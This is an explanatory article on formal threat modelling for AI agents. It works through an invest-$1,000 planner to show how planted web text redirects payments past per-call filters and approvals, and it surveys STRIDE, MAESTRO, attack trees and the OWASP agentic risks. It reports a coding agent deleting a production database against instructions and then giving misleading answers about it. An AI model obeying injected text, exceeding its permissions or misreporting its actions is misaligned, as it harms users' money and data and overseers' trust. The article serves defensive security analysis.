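# Formal threat modelling for AI agents: classifying risky behaviour and specifying it in temporal logic

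## Agents, threat models and records of behaviour

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through other software and uses the results to choose the next ones. An agent can look up an order, rewrite a file, pay an invoice or hand part of a job to another agent. In formal threat modelling for AI agents, a branch of computer security, analysts work out in advance how such a system could do harm. They describe the system and its possible attackers, classify the harmful behaviours, and then state what must never or always happen as formulas precise enough for a program to check. They write these formulas in temporal logic, a family of logics for statements about the order of events. Order matters because many of the harms an agent can do result from ordinary steps taken in the wrong sequence, such as making a bank transfer before the customer has approved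 it.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps, and the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email. An agent carries out such steps for the user by running the model in a loop. A program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model then either answers the user or names a tool and its inputs. If it names a tool, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer text back to the model. The loop stops when the model produces an answer and names no further tool.

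The loop can repeat many times before the user sees anything. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's coding agent, notes that the agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. The text grows with every call, and each model has a context window, a maximum amount of text that it can process at once. The agent therefore has to manage what stays in the window, which is one reason not to treat the model's working text as the record of what happened.

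A reviewer can't learn how an agent will behave just by reading its source code. Barke and Murali (2026) point out in *Agents as Software* that an agent's "program" is spread across prompts, tools, memories, policies and workflows, and that the agent may revise some of these while it runs. The model's output also varies from one run to the next. Most of the evidence about an agent therefore comes from its runs.

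### Tool calls and delegation

A tool call is a request by an agent to an outside program, such as a file store or a bank's programming interface (API). Before 2024, developers mostly wrote a separate connection for each data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic announced in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, gives all such connections one format. *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that defines tool calls, uses a weather service as its example. The request contains the tool's name, `get_weather`, and one argument, the location "New York". The reply contains a line of text with the temperature and conditions, which then goes to the model. A payment request would use the same format, with a payee and an amount instead of a location.

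The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person should always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require this, so a system can follow the protocol and still pay an invoice without asking anyone. The protocol also has no session linking one call to the next, so a bank's server that receives a transfer request cannot tell from the protocol whether the customer approved the payment a minute earlier. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays with the "host", the application that contains the model and manages its connections, and each server gets only the information it needs. This is sensible for privacy, but it means that the server that can move the money has the least information about what happened before the request.

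The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) covers delegation between agents. Google published it in April 2025, and Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, reduces it to four objects:

- an Agent Card, a file that states what an agent can do and how to reach it;
- a task, the unit of work, which passes through states such as working, completed and failed;
- a message, which carries text or data between the agents;
- an artifact, the product of the task.

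A2A treats the other agent as opaque. The delegating agent receives the other agent's card, the progress of the task and the result, but has no access to its tools, memory or plan. MCP connects an agent to its tools, while A2A connects it to other agents. A system will often use both, since an agent that accepts a task over A2A may need MCP to carry it out.

### A request to invest $1,000

In *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025) illustrate the use of A2A and MCP together with an automated financial planner. A user asks it to "create a budget and invest $1,000". A host agent (distinct from MCP's "host", which is an application) splits the request into sub-tasks and delegates them over A2A. A data agent gathers market data, a planning agent calculates the risk, and a transaction agent makes the investment,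 using MCP to reach the bank's API. Allegrini and colleagues require, among other things, that the transaction agent not invest before the planning agent has calculated the risk.

Suppose also that the data agent reads public web pages, including pages with brokers' payment details, and that the user must approve the payee before any money moves. The rest of the example leaves out the budget, because only the investment involves sending money.

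The web pages give an attacker a way in. A language model receives its instructions and its reading matter as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream guarantees that the model will treat a sentence from a web page as information and a sentence from the user as an order. Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker plants text in material that an agent reads, and the agent follows the text as an instruction. In the planner, the attack could go like this:

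1. The attacker publishes a page of market news with the added line that the broker's account has changed and that all payments must go to a new number.
2. The data agent reads the page and includes the new number in its report.
3. The host agent passes the number to the transaction agent.
4. The transaction agent calls the bank's transfer tool with the attacker's account as payee.

The attacker did not break into the bank or alter anyone's code. Allegrini and colleagues mention a variant in which a malicious external agent supplies the injected text, which also results in a transfer to an unauthorised account. Because the model's behaviour varies between runs, the same page may cause the transfer in one run but not in another, so a few clean test runs are weak evidence of safety.

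### What a threat model states

A threat model is a description of what needs protecting, who might attack it, what that attacker can do, and what counts as a breach. A first version for the planner might have the user's money as the thing to protect, and as the attacker anyone who can publish text on a page that the data agent reads. This attacker can write anything on that page, but cannot change the agents' code, forge the user's approval or enter the bank's systems. A breach is any transfer to a payee the user has not approved, or a second transfer under a single approval.

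Each clause affects the result. If the attacker could also forge approvals, a rule requiring approval before every transfer would offer no protection. Allegrini and colleagues define adversarial behaviour broadly, as an external deviation that compromises correctness, violates the system's invariants (conditions that must hold throughout a run) or exploits inconsistencies in its control flow. This definition covers the effects of an attack, but an analyst must also specify who the attacker is and how far their access goes to tell which defences are worth building.

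They also separate security, which concerns deliberate manipulation, from safety and functional failures, which can arise from a design flaw or a coding error without an attacker. The distinction matters for finding the cause of a loss but much less for detecting one, because an unapproved transfer breaks the rule whether a criminal or a bug produced it.

### Traces, and five runs of the planner

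To say whether a breach happened, an analyst needs a record. A trace is the ordered record of events in one run of a system. Barke and Murali propose to treat every execution of an agent as such a log, and they leave the choice of events to whoever designs the checks. For the planner, five kinds of event are enough:

- `request`: the user asks for the investment;
- `read_web`: the data agent reads a web page;
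- `risk_done`: the planning agent finishes its risk calculation;
- `approve(p)`: the user approves a payment of $1,000 to payee p;
- `transfer(p)`: the transaction agent sends $1,000 to payee p.

The payee is either the broker or the attacker, but these labels are only for the reader's convenience. A real log would contain two account numbers and nothing to show which is the attacker's, so a usable rule can't be "never pay the attacker". It has to compare the payee with something else in the trace.

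| Run | Events, in order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | `request`, `read_web`, `risk_done`, `approve(broker)`, `transfer(broker)` | The user approved the broker, and the broker received the money once. |
| B | `request`, `read_web`, `risk_done`, `transfer(attacker)` | Nobody approved anything, and the attacker received the money. |
| C | `request`, `read_web`, `risk_done`, `approve(broker)`, `transfer(broker)`, `transfer(broker)` | The broker received the money twice on one approval. |
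| D | `request`, `read_web`, `risk_done`, `approve(broker)`, `transfer(attacker)` | The user approved the broker, and the attacker received the money. |
| E | `request`, `read_web`, `risk_done`, `approve(attacker)`, `transfer(attacker)` | Planted text misled the user into approving the attacker's account. |

A log shows only what its designer chose to record. Barke and Murali give the example of an email agent under a rule about which messages it may answer. The agent reads a message, leaks a password and sends a reply. If the log records only reading and sending email, the run looks faultless. The planner's events similarly omit the amount, so a transfer of $9,000 would appear as the same `transfer(broker)` unless someone added the sum to the event. When a task is delegated over A2A to a transaction agent run by an outside company, the host agent sees the task go from working to completed,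 but the trace includes the transfer itself only if that company reports it.

### Why checking one action at a time fails

A filter that inspects each tool call by itself can confirm that the call names a real tool, that the amount is $1,000 and that the payee's account exists. It correctly passes the transfer in run A. If we deleted the approval from run A and changed nothing else, the call to the bank would be identical, so the filter would wrongly pass it. Checking the call's contents more thoroughly wouldn't help, because the two cases differ only in an earlier event.

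Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, argue that current guardrails, the filters placed around agents to stop harmful actions, fall short on this kind of violation. Their examples are an agent that opens sensitive data before authenticating the user and one that pays a refund to an unauthorised payment method. Barke and Murali describe a refund request that has a valid order number and amount but is still wrong because the customer hasn't yet returned the item.

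Some of the planner's faulty runs take more history to catch than others. A fixed list of permitted payees would stop runs B and D without any history, provided that someone had put the broker on the list and kept the attacker off it. Nobody can draw up that list in advance for a system that finds new brokers on the web, so the check has to rely on the user's approval instead. A check that looks for any earlier approval stops run B. It misses run D, where the user approved a different payee, so the check must also match the payee's name to the approved one. Run C passes even this check because both of its transfers go to the approved payee, and the fault shows only when the number of transfers is compared with the number of approvals. A shopping agent can cause the same problem by making several purchases that are each acceptable alone but together exceed the user's budget.

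If a designer puts the history into the call, the check on order and number moves to the bank. The bank might issue a confirmation token when the user approves a payment, tie the token to one payee, and refuse any transfer that arrives without it. Barke and Murali list a rule of this kind among the properties worth specifying, with the condition that no one may use the token twice. This is a good design, and it would stop runs B, C and D, but the bank can only enforce it by remembering which tokens it has issued and which the agent has already spent.

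Run E is harder to rule out because the approval comes first, the payees match, and there is one transfer for one approval. The attacker gets the money, but this isn't a breach under the threat model above, because the user approved the payee. To rule it out, the analyst must widen the definition of a breach to include approvals based on planted text, and the trace must then record where the account number came from.

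### The order of work

Work on a system like the planner starts with a description of its agents, what each one can reach, and where text from strangers can enter. The analyst then classifies the risky behaviours, so that a mismatch like run D has a name and others can look for it in their own systems. Next the analyst writes the specification, turning a sentence such as "no transfer without a matching approval" into a temporal formula. Before deployment, a program checks whether any possible run of the design breaks the formula. Once the system is live, a monitor reads events as they occur and can block a transfer before it reaches the bank. Barke and Murali describe a similar sequence, but they also use failures seen in operation to improve the specifications. The last step is to test the whole system under attack and count how often the user gets the investment and keeps the money safe,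 because a run like E can satisfy every formula the analyst thought to write.

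## Describing the system and the attacker

A threat model starts with a description of the system that is detailed enough to show where an attacker could get in. The analyst can produce it in six steps:

1. List the components, including people and outside services.
2. List the assets, meaning whatever the user or the operator could lose.
3. Write down each component's privileges: what it can read, change or spend.
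4. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust.
5. At each boundary, state what the attacker can insert, change, read or block.
6. State what the attacker cannot do anywhere.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agent systems, places the main boundaries where outside content enters the model's context, where stored memory enters a new session, and where requests pass from agent to tool or from one agent to another. In a teaching exercise in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), students diagram the system and draw a separate boundary between the agent and each tool it calls. A single boundary around the whole agent would not distinguish a tool that reads the weather from one that moves money.

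### The planner's inventory

The investment planner needs one addition. Suppose that the host agent finds its data agent in a public registry, where anyone can publish an Agent Card. The operator, the company that runs the planner, chose the other agents itself. The components and their privileges are then:

- the user, who makes the request and approves the payee;
- the host agent, which can pick a data agent, pass on results and ask the user for approval;
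- the data agent, which can read public web pages but cannot reach the bank;
- the planning agent, which calculates the risk and has no other access;
- the transaction agent, which holds the bank credential and can call the transfer tool;
- the log, which records the events of each run;
- the bank, the registry and the web pages, which the operator doesn't control.

The main asset is the money in the user's account. That means the whole balance, because the credential could move more than $1,000. The credential, the user's approval and the log are also worth protecting.

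The attacker wants the $1,000. They can publish web pages and register an agent, and they know how the planner works. They cannot steal the bank credential or the cryptographic keys that protect messages between the agents. As before, they also cannot forge an approval, change the operator's code or break into the bank.

| Boundary | What crosses it | What the attacker can do there |
|---|---|---|
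| Web page to data agent | Market news, payment details | Write any text, and change it between visits |
| Registry to host agent | Agent Cards | Publish a card with false claims, but not edit anyone else's |
| Data agent to host agent | The report | Write all of it if the host agent picked the attacker's agent; otherwise only influence it through a web page |
| Host agent to planning agent | Market data | Influence the data |
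| Host agent to user | The payee to approve | Influence which account number appears |
| Host agent to transaction agent | Payee and amount | Influence the payee |
| Transaction agent to bank | The transfer request | Influence the payee, but not send a request |

The attacker can insert material only at the first three boundaries, but an account number they wrote can pass through all the others, which a list of entry points alone would not show. The table also assumes that the operator chose the transaction agent. If the host agent also picked the transaction agent from the registry, the attacker could register one and wait for the planner to send it the payment.

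### What STRIDE finds

STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, is a list of six kinds of threat whose initials make up the name. Analysts usually apply it to a data-flow diagram. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) lists the four kinds of element in such a diagram (external entities, processes, data stores and data flows) and explains that STRIDE links each kind to the threats it typically faces, such as information disclosure for a data store.

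| Category | Meaning | In the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be someone else | The attacker's agent registers under a name close to a known data provider's |
| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | Someone alters the payee on its way to the transaction agent |
| Repudiation | Denying an action that no record can prove | The attacker's agent denies having supplied the account number |
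| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong party | The host agent includes the user's balance in the task it sends to the data agent |
| Denial of service | Making the system unavailable | The attacker's agent accepts the task and never replies |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights one shouldn't have | The data agent gets access to the transfer tool |

This review gives the operator reasons to check who is behind an Agent Card, keep signed copies of reports, send the data agent only what it needs and set a time limit on its task. The attacker has no keys, so they cannot carry out the tampering listed in the table.

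But the same review can pass run D, in which the user approved the broker and the user's $1,000 went to the attacker, because each component passes its own check. The attacker owns the web page, so writing on it isn't tampering. The data agent accurately reports what the page says. Forwarding the payee is the host agent's job, and the transaction agent has permission to make transfers.

Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, makes this argument from his own reviews of agent systems. His example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot that led to a data leak without any click from the victim. In his account, the attack moved the system through a series of legitimate states, so a review of the whole path would find the problem but a component-by-component review would not.

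An analyst could classify run D as an elevation of privilege under STRIDE, because a web page gained the power to choose a payee. But they would see this only by following the account number through four components, and a checklist applied to one component at a time gives them no reason to do that.

Several authors have instead extended the categories. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to AI and uses trained models to find them in architecture diagrams. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) widens tampering to include contaminated training data, and treats elevation of privilege as jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Neither of the *STRIDE-AI* changes would catch run D, because nobody touched the training data or asked for anything the model would normally refuse. *STRIDE-AI* also has analysts build attack trees, which are more helpful here.

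### The seven layers of MAESTRO

MAESTRO divides the system by technology. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published it through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in February 2025. His complaint about STRIDE is that it has no place for threats such as data poisoning and doesn't explicitly consider how several agents affect each other. MAESTRO has seven layers, each with its own list of threats:

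1. Foundation models: the language models themselves.
2. Data operations: the storage and preparation of data for the agents.
3. Agent frameworks: the software toolkits used to build agents.
4. Deployment and infrastructure: the servers and cloud services they run on.
5. Evaluation and observability: testing, monitoring and logs.
6. Security and compliance: controls that cut across all the other layers.
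7. Agent ecosystem: the marketplace where agents meet users and other agents.

The seventh layer is the most useful for the planner, because STRIDE has no category for an agent marketplace. Huang's list for this layer includes false descriptions of an agent's capabilities and manipulation of the discovery mechanism to promote malicious agents. The attacker could do the first by publishing a card, and might manage the second with fake ratings alone. The list also includes a compromised registry, in which someone alters other agents' entries, but this attacker can't do that. At layer 2, the account number in the report counts as tampered data. Layer 5 covers the log, which the attacker cannot reach directly, although a report from their agent could put false information into it. Attacks on the model's weights, the toolkits and the servers need access that this attacker doesn't have.

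The planted web page is harder to assign to a layer. Prompt injection isn't on any of the seven lists under that name, and Huang mentions it only later, as a risk of chatbots that accept a wide range of inputs. Schneider puts poisoned documents in layers 2 and 3 together. The layers are therefore better for finding forgotten parts of the system than for classifying attacks, and Schneider uses them for that check at the end of his procedure. Huang does tell analysts to go through each layer separately and then look for threats that cross layers. In one of his examples, an attacker enters through the servers, plants data in an agent's store and so corrupts the next version of the model.

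### Tracing an attack through several components

Schneider follows a concrete attack from its entry point as far as it goes. In one of his hypothetical scenarios, a customer sends a support request with hidden instructions. A triage agent passes them to a knowledge agent, which passes them to a transaction agent, which changes an account. The supervising agent logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol. To detect this, a monitor would have to compare the whole sequence of actions with what the customer originally asked for.

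Schneider then turns the scenario into an attack tree, with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it branching out below. The attacker needs every branch at an AND node but only one at an OR node. He recommends writing the goal as a short story about a particular person, because a vague goal such as "compromise the agent" produces a vague tree. For the planner, the story could be: "As the owner of a market-data agent, I want the planner to pay my account, so that I get the user's $1,000."

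```
GOAL: the attacker's account receives $1,000
AND
├─ The attacker's account number enters the system
│  OR
│  ├─ the data agent reads a planted web page
│  └─ the host agent picks the attacker's data agent
├─ The host agent passes the number on as the payee
└─ The transaction agent makes the transfer
   OR
   ├─ with no approval                        (run B)
   ├─ with an approval for the broker         (run D)
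   └─ with an approval for the attacker       (run E)
```

An attacker has two ways in and three ways to get the money out, which makes six attacks. A filter on web pages blocks three and leaves the three that start in the registry. A check that the payee matches the approval blocks four and leaves the two that end in run E. All six pass through the middle branch, so the most effective change would be to stop taking account numbers from the data agent's report. The planner would then need another source for brokers' account numbers, and the analyst would have to add that source to the inventory.

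An AND node in an attack tree requires all its branches but doesn't specify their order. The tree looks the same whether the user approves a payment before or after the transfer goes out. Attack trees are good for finding attacks, but a rule against those attacks must be written in a language that can express order.

### The Dolev-Yao attacker

Cryptographers already have a standard formal model of an attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao. The attacker has complete control of the network and can intercept, change, replay and invent messages, but it cannot break encryption, so it can't read or forge a protected message without the key. A protocol is secure in this model if no combination of these actions leads to a breach.

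Unlike the planner's attacker, this attacker could cut the connection after the bank receives a transfer request but before the confirmation gets back. If the transaction agent then sends the request again, the broker gets paid twice, as in run C. An ordinary network fault can have the same effect.

In another respect, though, the Dolev-Yao attacker is too weak. Protocol analysis assumes that honest participants follow a fixed program, so the attacker can change which messages they receive but not the program they run. In the planner, a message can do something close to replacing the program. The planted line reaches the host agent in a properly encrypted message from a genuine data agent, and the host agent's model may then follow it as an instruction. The encryption worked and nobody stole a key, so an analysis of the network alone would reveal no attack.

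*AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) gives the Dolev-Yao attacker three more powers. The attacker can inject instructions through tool outputs, forge or exaggerate the documents that list an agent's capabilities, and pass on delegated permissions beyond their original scope. The planner's attacker can inject instructions through web pages and exaggerate its capabilities on its own Agent Card. The third power would matter if the host agent gave the data agent permissions that the data agent could pass to another agent, and A2A has no mechanism to detect or prevent this.

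### Principal trust inversion

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviews 116 papers up to April 2026 and gives a general explanation for attacks of this kind. An agent should rank its principals, the sources of its instructions, typically with the developer first, then the operator, the user and finally the environment, which includes web pages and tool results. When instructions conflict, the agent should follow the higher-ranked principal. Most agents don't enforce this ranking when material enters from the environment, and they implicitly treat that material as highly trusted. Chu calls this principal trust inversion. In run B, a web page overrides the operator's rule that the user must approve the payee.

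Chu claims that trust inversion causes every attack in the survey on the tool layer, where agents call outside programs. A defence that doesn't label tool results by trust would then leave the cause in place. This claim seems too strong. Elsewhere, the survey attributes "nearly all" such attacks to trust inversion, and a single author classified all the papers without a second person to check. The same layer includes cases where an agent makes a series of authorised calls whose combined effect goes beyond what anyone authorised. Trust labels seem unlikely to stop those if all the instructions came from the user. Run C doesn't need trust inversion either. Trust inversion is still a good explanation for the planted web page, and labels that show where text came from would also help to detect run E.

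According to Chu, AI agents lack the kind of formal security model that cryptographers have, and building one would take three things:

- a formal language for describing agents' behaviour and the security properties they should have;
- a model of what an adversary can do;
- theorems that let analysts combine proofs about single components into a proof about a system of many agents.

Temporal logic could serve as the specification language. The theorems are the hardest part, because a host agent that is safe with an honest data agent may be unsafe with a malicious one.

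### Making the attacker formal

The table of boundaries can be turned into a model of the adversary by treating the attacker as a process that runs alongside the planner. At any step it may do nothing or take one of a few named actions:

- `plant(x)`: put text x on a web page;
- `register(c)`: publish Agent Card c in the registry;
- `report(x)`: return x as the data agent's report, if the host agent picked the attacker's agent.

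The attacker has no action for giving an approval or calling the bank, so the model's structure enforces these limits. The attacker's three actions don't appear in the planner's log, so a rule about traces can only use events that the planner records.

Let S be the planner and φ (phi) the specification, such as "no transfer without a matching approval". Let *a* be one full list of the attacker's choices, including what to insert, where and when. Traces(S, *a*) is the set of runs that could follow, usually more than one because the model's output varies. The planner is secure if

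∀*a* ∀σ ∈ Traces(S, *a*): σ ⊨ φ

or in words, if for every list of choices *a*, every run σ (sigma) that could follow satisfies φ. This also covers attackers who react to what they see, because any run in which they do so is also a run for some fixed list of choices.

A program can't try every possible web page, so the analyst represents each page by the payee it names and what the agents might do after reading it. To be cautious, the analyst assumes that an agent that has read the attacker's text may make any call its tools allow. Under this assumption, the planner fails immediately if the only safeguard is an instruction to the model to ask for approval. A safeguard has to work even when the model doesn't follow its instructions, as the bank's confirmation token would.

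*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines a similar attacker precisely enough for machine-checked proofs. The attacker writes the untrusted content and also chooses how the model reacts to it, through a "parser" that determines which text the model treats as an instruction and an "oracle" that determines when it obeys. The attacker doesn't control the agent's plan, the monitor that checks its calls, or trusted inputs such as approvals. One combination of parser and oracle that causes a leak is enough to prove that an agent is insecure. Dongol's strongest positive results cover every combination, but they assume that each injection produces a single call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

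One of Dongol's examples shows why the attacker must be able to act at any step. A user approves an email reply, and the approval permits the next email whatever it contains. If the model follows a planted instruction after the approval but before the reply goes out, the attacker's email uses up the approval and the monitor blocks the real reply, which is the same fault as in run D. If the planner's model followed the instruction earlier, it might skip the approval, as in run B, or show the user the attacker's account number, as in run E.

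Assuming the worst about the model rules out some designs that would usually work, since real models ignore many injections. The assumption is still justified, because attackers can adapt. Dongol cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. But Dongol's theorems don't apply to the planner. They concern data leaks from a single agent whose plan is fixed before it reads anything untrusted, while the planner has several agents and the loss is a misdirected payment.

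Faults that can occur without an attacker should have their own actions in the model. Zheng and Zhang separate the protocol's normal steps, events in the environment such as network errors, and the adversary's moves. When a program finds a run that breaks the specification, the analyst can then see whether the violation required an attacker. In run C, the analyst would see a lost confirmation and a second attempt, a bug that should be fixed regardless of who might exploit it.

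### Common errors

The most basic error is to leave out the attacker. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 systems that let users set permissions for their agents, and six of them specify no threat model. Without one, nobody can say what it would mean for the permissions to fail. Some of the others trust the companies that supply tools, while others treat them as adversaries, so a claim to stop unauthorised actions may mean different things for different systems. Three aim only to stop sensitive data from leaking, which would not be enough for a planner that can lose money without revealing anything. *AgentArmor* (2025), a defence against prompt injection, is clearer than most because it separates its assumptions about the setting, the attacker and the defender. For example, it assumes that tools behave as specified, so it makes no claim about malicious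 tools.

Giving the attacker only one way in is also a mistake. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) considers four kinds of attack, in each of which the attacker controls just one channel (the user's request, outside content, the agent's memory or an installed skill). That is reasonable for measuring each attack separately, but the planner's attacker controls both a web page and a registered agent. If the host agent checks the account number in the report against a public web page, the attacker could have written both the report and the page, and the check would make the false number look more reliable.

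Analysts can also underestimate what the attacker knows. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) separates knowledge of the model, which may include its weights or only its outputs, from knowledge of the task, such as exact file names or recipient addresses. An attacker who knows which broker the planner uses can write a more convincing notice about a changed account number, so testing with generic injections may make the planner look safer than it is.

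Finally, an attacker can obtain a person's approval by misleading them, which is all that run E requires, yet analysts often treat approval as out of the attacker's reach. Schneider also warns that people who have to approve too many requests start approving them without reading. A rule that requires approval before every transfer therefore protects the user only if they can recognise a wrong account number, and the threat model should include that assumption too.

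## Classifying the risky behaviour of agents

After describing the planner and its attacker, the analyst lists the ways the planner could do harm. A taxonomy, or classification with stated categories, lets people who work on different systems recognise the same fault and check for faults they may have overlooked. Security groups and researchers have published several taxonomies for AI agents. These often put the same incident under different headings, mostly because they classify different parts of it.

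### Attack, behaviour and harm

An incident can include an attack, the agent's behaviour, and a resulting harm. In run D, the attacker planted an account number on a web page, the transaction agent paid an account the user had not approved, and the user lost $1,000. "Prompt injection" describes the attack, "unauthorised transfer" the agent's behaviour, and "financial loss" the harm. A taxonomy that has all three as categories would list run D three times.

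Some incidents lack one of these parts. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 public records of agent-related events and notes separately what acted, how the event became public and whether a real party suffered harm. It labels EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Schneider analysed, as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. In July 2025, by contrast, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The harm was real, but no attacker was involved.

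An attack can also succeed only partly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between model compromise (the attack changes the model's response), agent compromise (it changes the agent's goal, plan or chosen action) and system impact (it causes a verifiable harmful change outside the agent). In the planner, the host agent's model might mention the attacker's account number in a summary (model compromise), the host agent might forward it as the payee (agent compromise), and the bank might send the money (system impact). A test that counts mentions will report far more successful attacks than one that counts transfers.

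The agent's behaviour is the most useful part of an attack to classify when writing a specification. If an attacker gets an agent to transfer a user's money, the transfer appears in the planner's log, and a program can stop it. The attacker's own actions don't appear in the log, and the harm may become visible only when the user checks their bank balance.

### What the behaviour touches

The simplest way to group an agent's behaviour is by what the agent acts on. This grouping also shows the analyst what to record in the trace.

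| What it touches | Risky behaviour | Example in the planner | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and APIs | Wrong inputs, too many calls, calls at the wrong time | Two transfers on one approval | Each call and its inputs |
| Data | Obeying instructions found in data, or sending private data to the wrong party | The host agent sends the user's balance to the data agent | The source and recipient of each item |
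| Memory | Saving false information, or relying on it later | The planner saves the attacker's account as the broker's | When each item entered memory, and from where |
| Other agents | Trusting the wrong agent, or giving it too much authority | The host agent lets the data agent make transfers | The sender, the recipient and the permissions passed on |

A tool call can be harmful without breaking any rule by itself. *Securing Agentic AI* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) describes an attacker who extracts sensitive data by getting an agent to combine a permitted data-retrieval function with a poorly isolated tool for running code. To catch this attack, an analyst has to classify the combination of calls.

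Memory makes the record harder to keep because the cause and the harm can occur in different runs. Suppose the planner saved brokers' account numbers for later use. The attacker's number could enter memory from a planted web page in March and be used for a payment in April. The trace of the April run would not include that page, so the log must record where a remembered number came from.

The groups overlap. In run D, the attacker's account number arrived as data, passed between agents in messages and ended up in a tool call. If an analyst has to choose one group, tool calls is the sensible choice here, because the transfer is the last step at which anyone can prevent the loss.

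### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

The best-known taxonomy is the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (2025), an open-source community that publishes security guidance. OWASP released it in December 2025, after more than a year of work with over 100 contributors from research and industry. A review board with members from NIST (the US standards institute), the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. The list gives developers and security teams a starting point, and includes examples and suggested defences. The table below gives an example of each risk, based on *Agentic Security*, a presentation by one of the project's leaders, Sotiropoulos (2026).

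| Code and name | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text changes what the agent is trying to do | Hidden text in an email thread turns a request for a summary into a message that leaks the thread |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | An agent asked to clear out old items deletes valid records and sends the data to an outsider |
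| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | An agent uses authority it shouldn't have | An access token leaks to a less privileged agent, which deletes a private code repository |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, plug-in or agent is malicious or compromised | A tool returns false guidance, and the agent follows it with its own credentials |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | An agent reads a web page and runs the attacker's script |
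| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in memory or stored documents affects later tasks | An assistant saves an attacker's text and gives wrong answers weeks later |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | A fake agent copies a real agent's description and receives its messages |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through several agents | A false alarm leads other defence agents to shut down a working network |
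| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person trusts the agent too much and approves something harmful | A finance worker approves a fraudulent payment because an assistant reports that it met the company's policy |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | Replit's coding agent deletes the database and then gives misleading answers about it |

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names an incident for six of its ten risks and describes the other four (ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI09) in general terms. Press coverage was therefore only partly right to present the list as a product of real incidents rather than theory.

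The ten entries also differ in kind. ASI01 and ASI07 describe attacks, ASI02 and ASI05 describe what the agent does, ASI04 describes a weakness in how people build the system, and ASI08 describes how a fault spreads. One incident can therefore belong under several entries. In Sotiropoulos's example for ASI09, a poisoned memory entry had influenced the assistant's check of the payment, so ASI06 applies as well.

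Kumar and colleagues measured this overlap when they assigned the codes to the records in their registry. They set the minimum evidence for each code. ASI02, for instance, requires that the agent use a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its granted privileges. Of the 487 records, 451 were within the list's scope. These received 964 codes, about two each, and 350 of the records had more than one. The overlap helps with searching, since a search for memory poisoning should find an incident that also involved tool misuse, but it means that adding up the codes doesn't give the number of incidents.

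A set of codes also leaves out the order of events. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes a chain in which goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then cascading failures, and then human over-trust. Another incident could have the same four codes but begin with over-trust, when a person gave the agent excessive permissions that an attacker then exploited.

Indusface and Snyk, two security companies that teach the list, explain ASI10 differently. Indusface describes it as misalignment that develops without any attacker. Snyk says that a rogue agent may begin to diverge after a prompt injection, and that the category covers its behaviour from then on. If a planted web page led the transaction agent to keep paying the attacker in later tasks, ASI10 would include the case under Snyk's reading but not under Indusface's. Sotiropoulos's definition covers "compromised or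 malicious agents", which supports Snyk's reading.

Snyk and the trade publication SC Media both point out that each of a rogue agent's actions can look legitimate. A control that checks one action at a time would miss such an agent, for the same reason that a filter on single tool calls misses an unapproved transfer.

### ATFAA

Narajala and Narayan published their taxonomy, the Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents (ATFAA), in April 2025. They reviewed recent research, derived further attacks from how agents are built, asked a panel of seven security and AI practitioners for comments, and compared the result with known incidents. ATFAA has nine threats in five domains. Each threat has a STRIDE label, so companies that already use STRIDE can add the threats to their existing reviews.

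| Domain | Threat | What the attacker does | STRIDE label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive architecture | T1 Reasoning path hijacking | Leads the agent's reasoning to a harmful conclusion | Tampering |
| Cognitive architecture | T2 Objective function corruption and drift | Changes the agent's goals, suddenly or gradually | Tampering |
| Temporal persistence | T3 Knowledge and memory poisoning, belief loops | Plants false information that the agent later treats as evidence | Tampering, information disclosure |
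| Operational execution | T4 Unauthorised action execution | Gets the agent to exceed its permissions or combine permitted actions harmfully | Elevation of privilege |
| Operational execution | T5 Computational resource manipulation | Makes the agent use up its computing resources | Denial of service |
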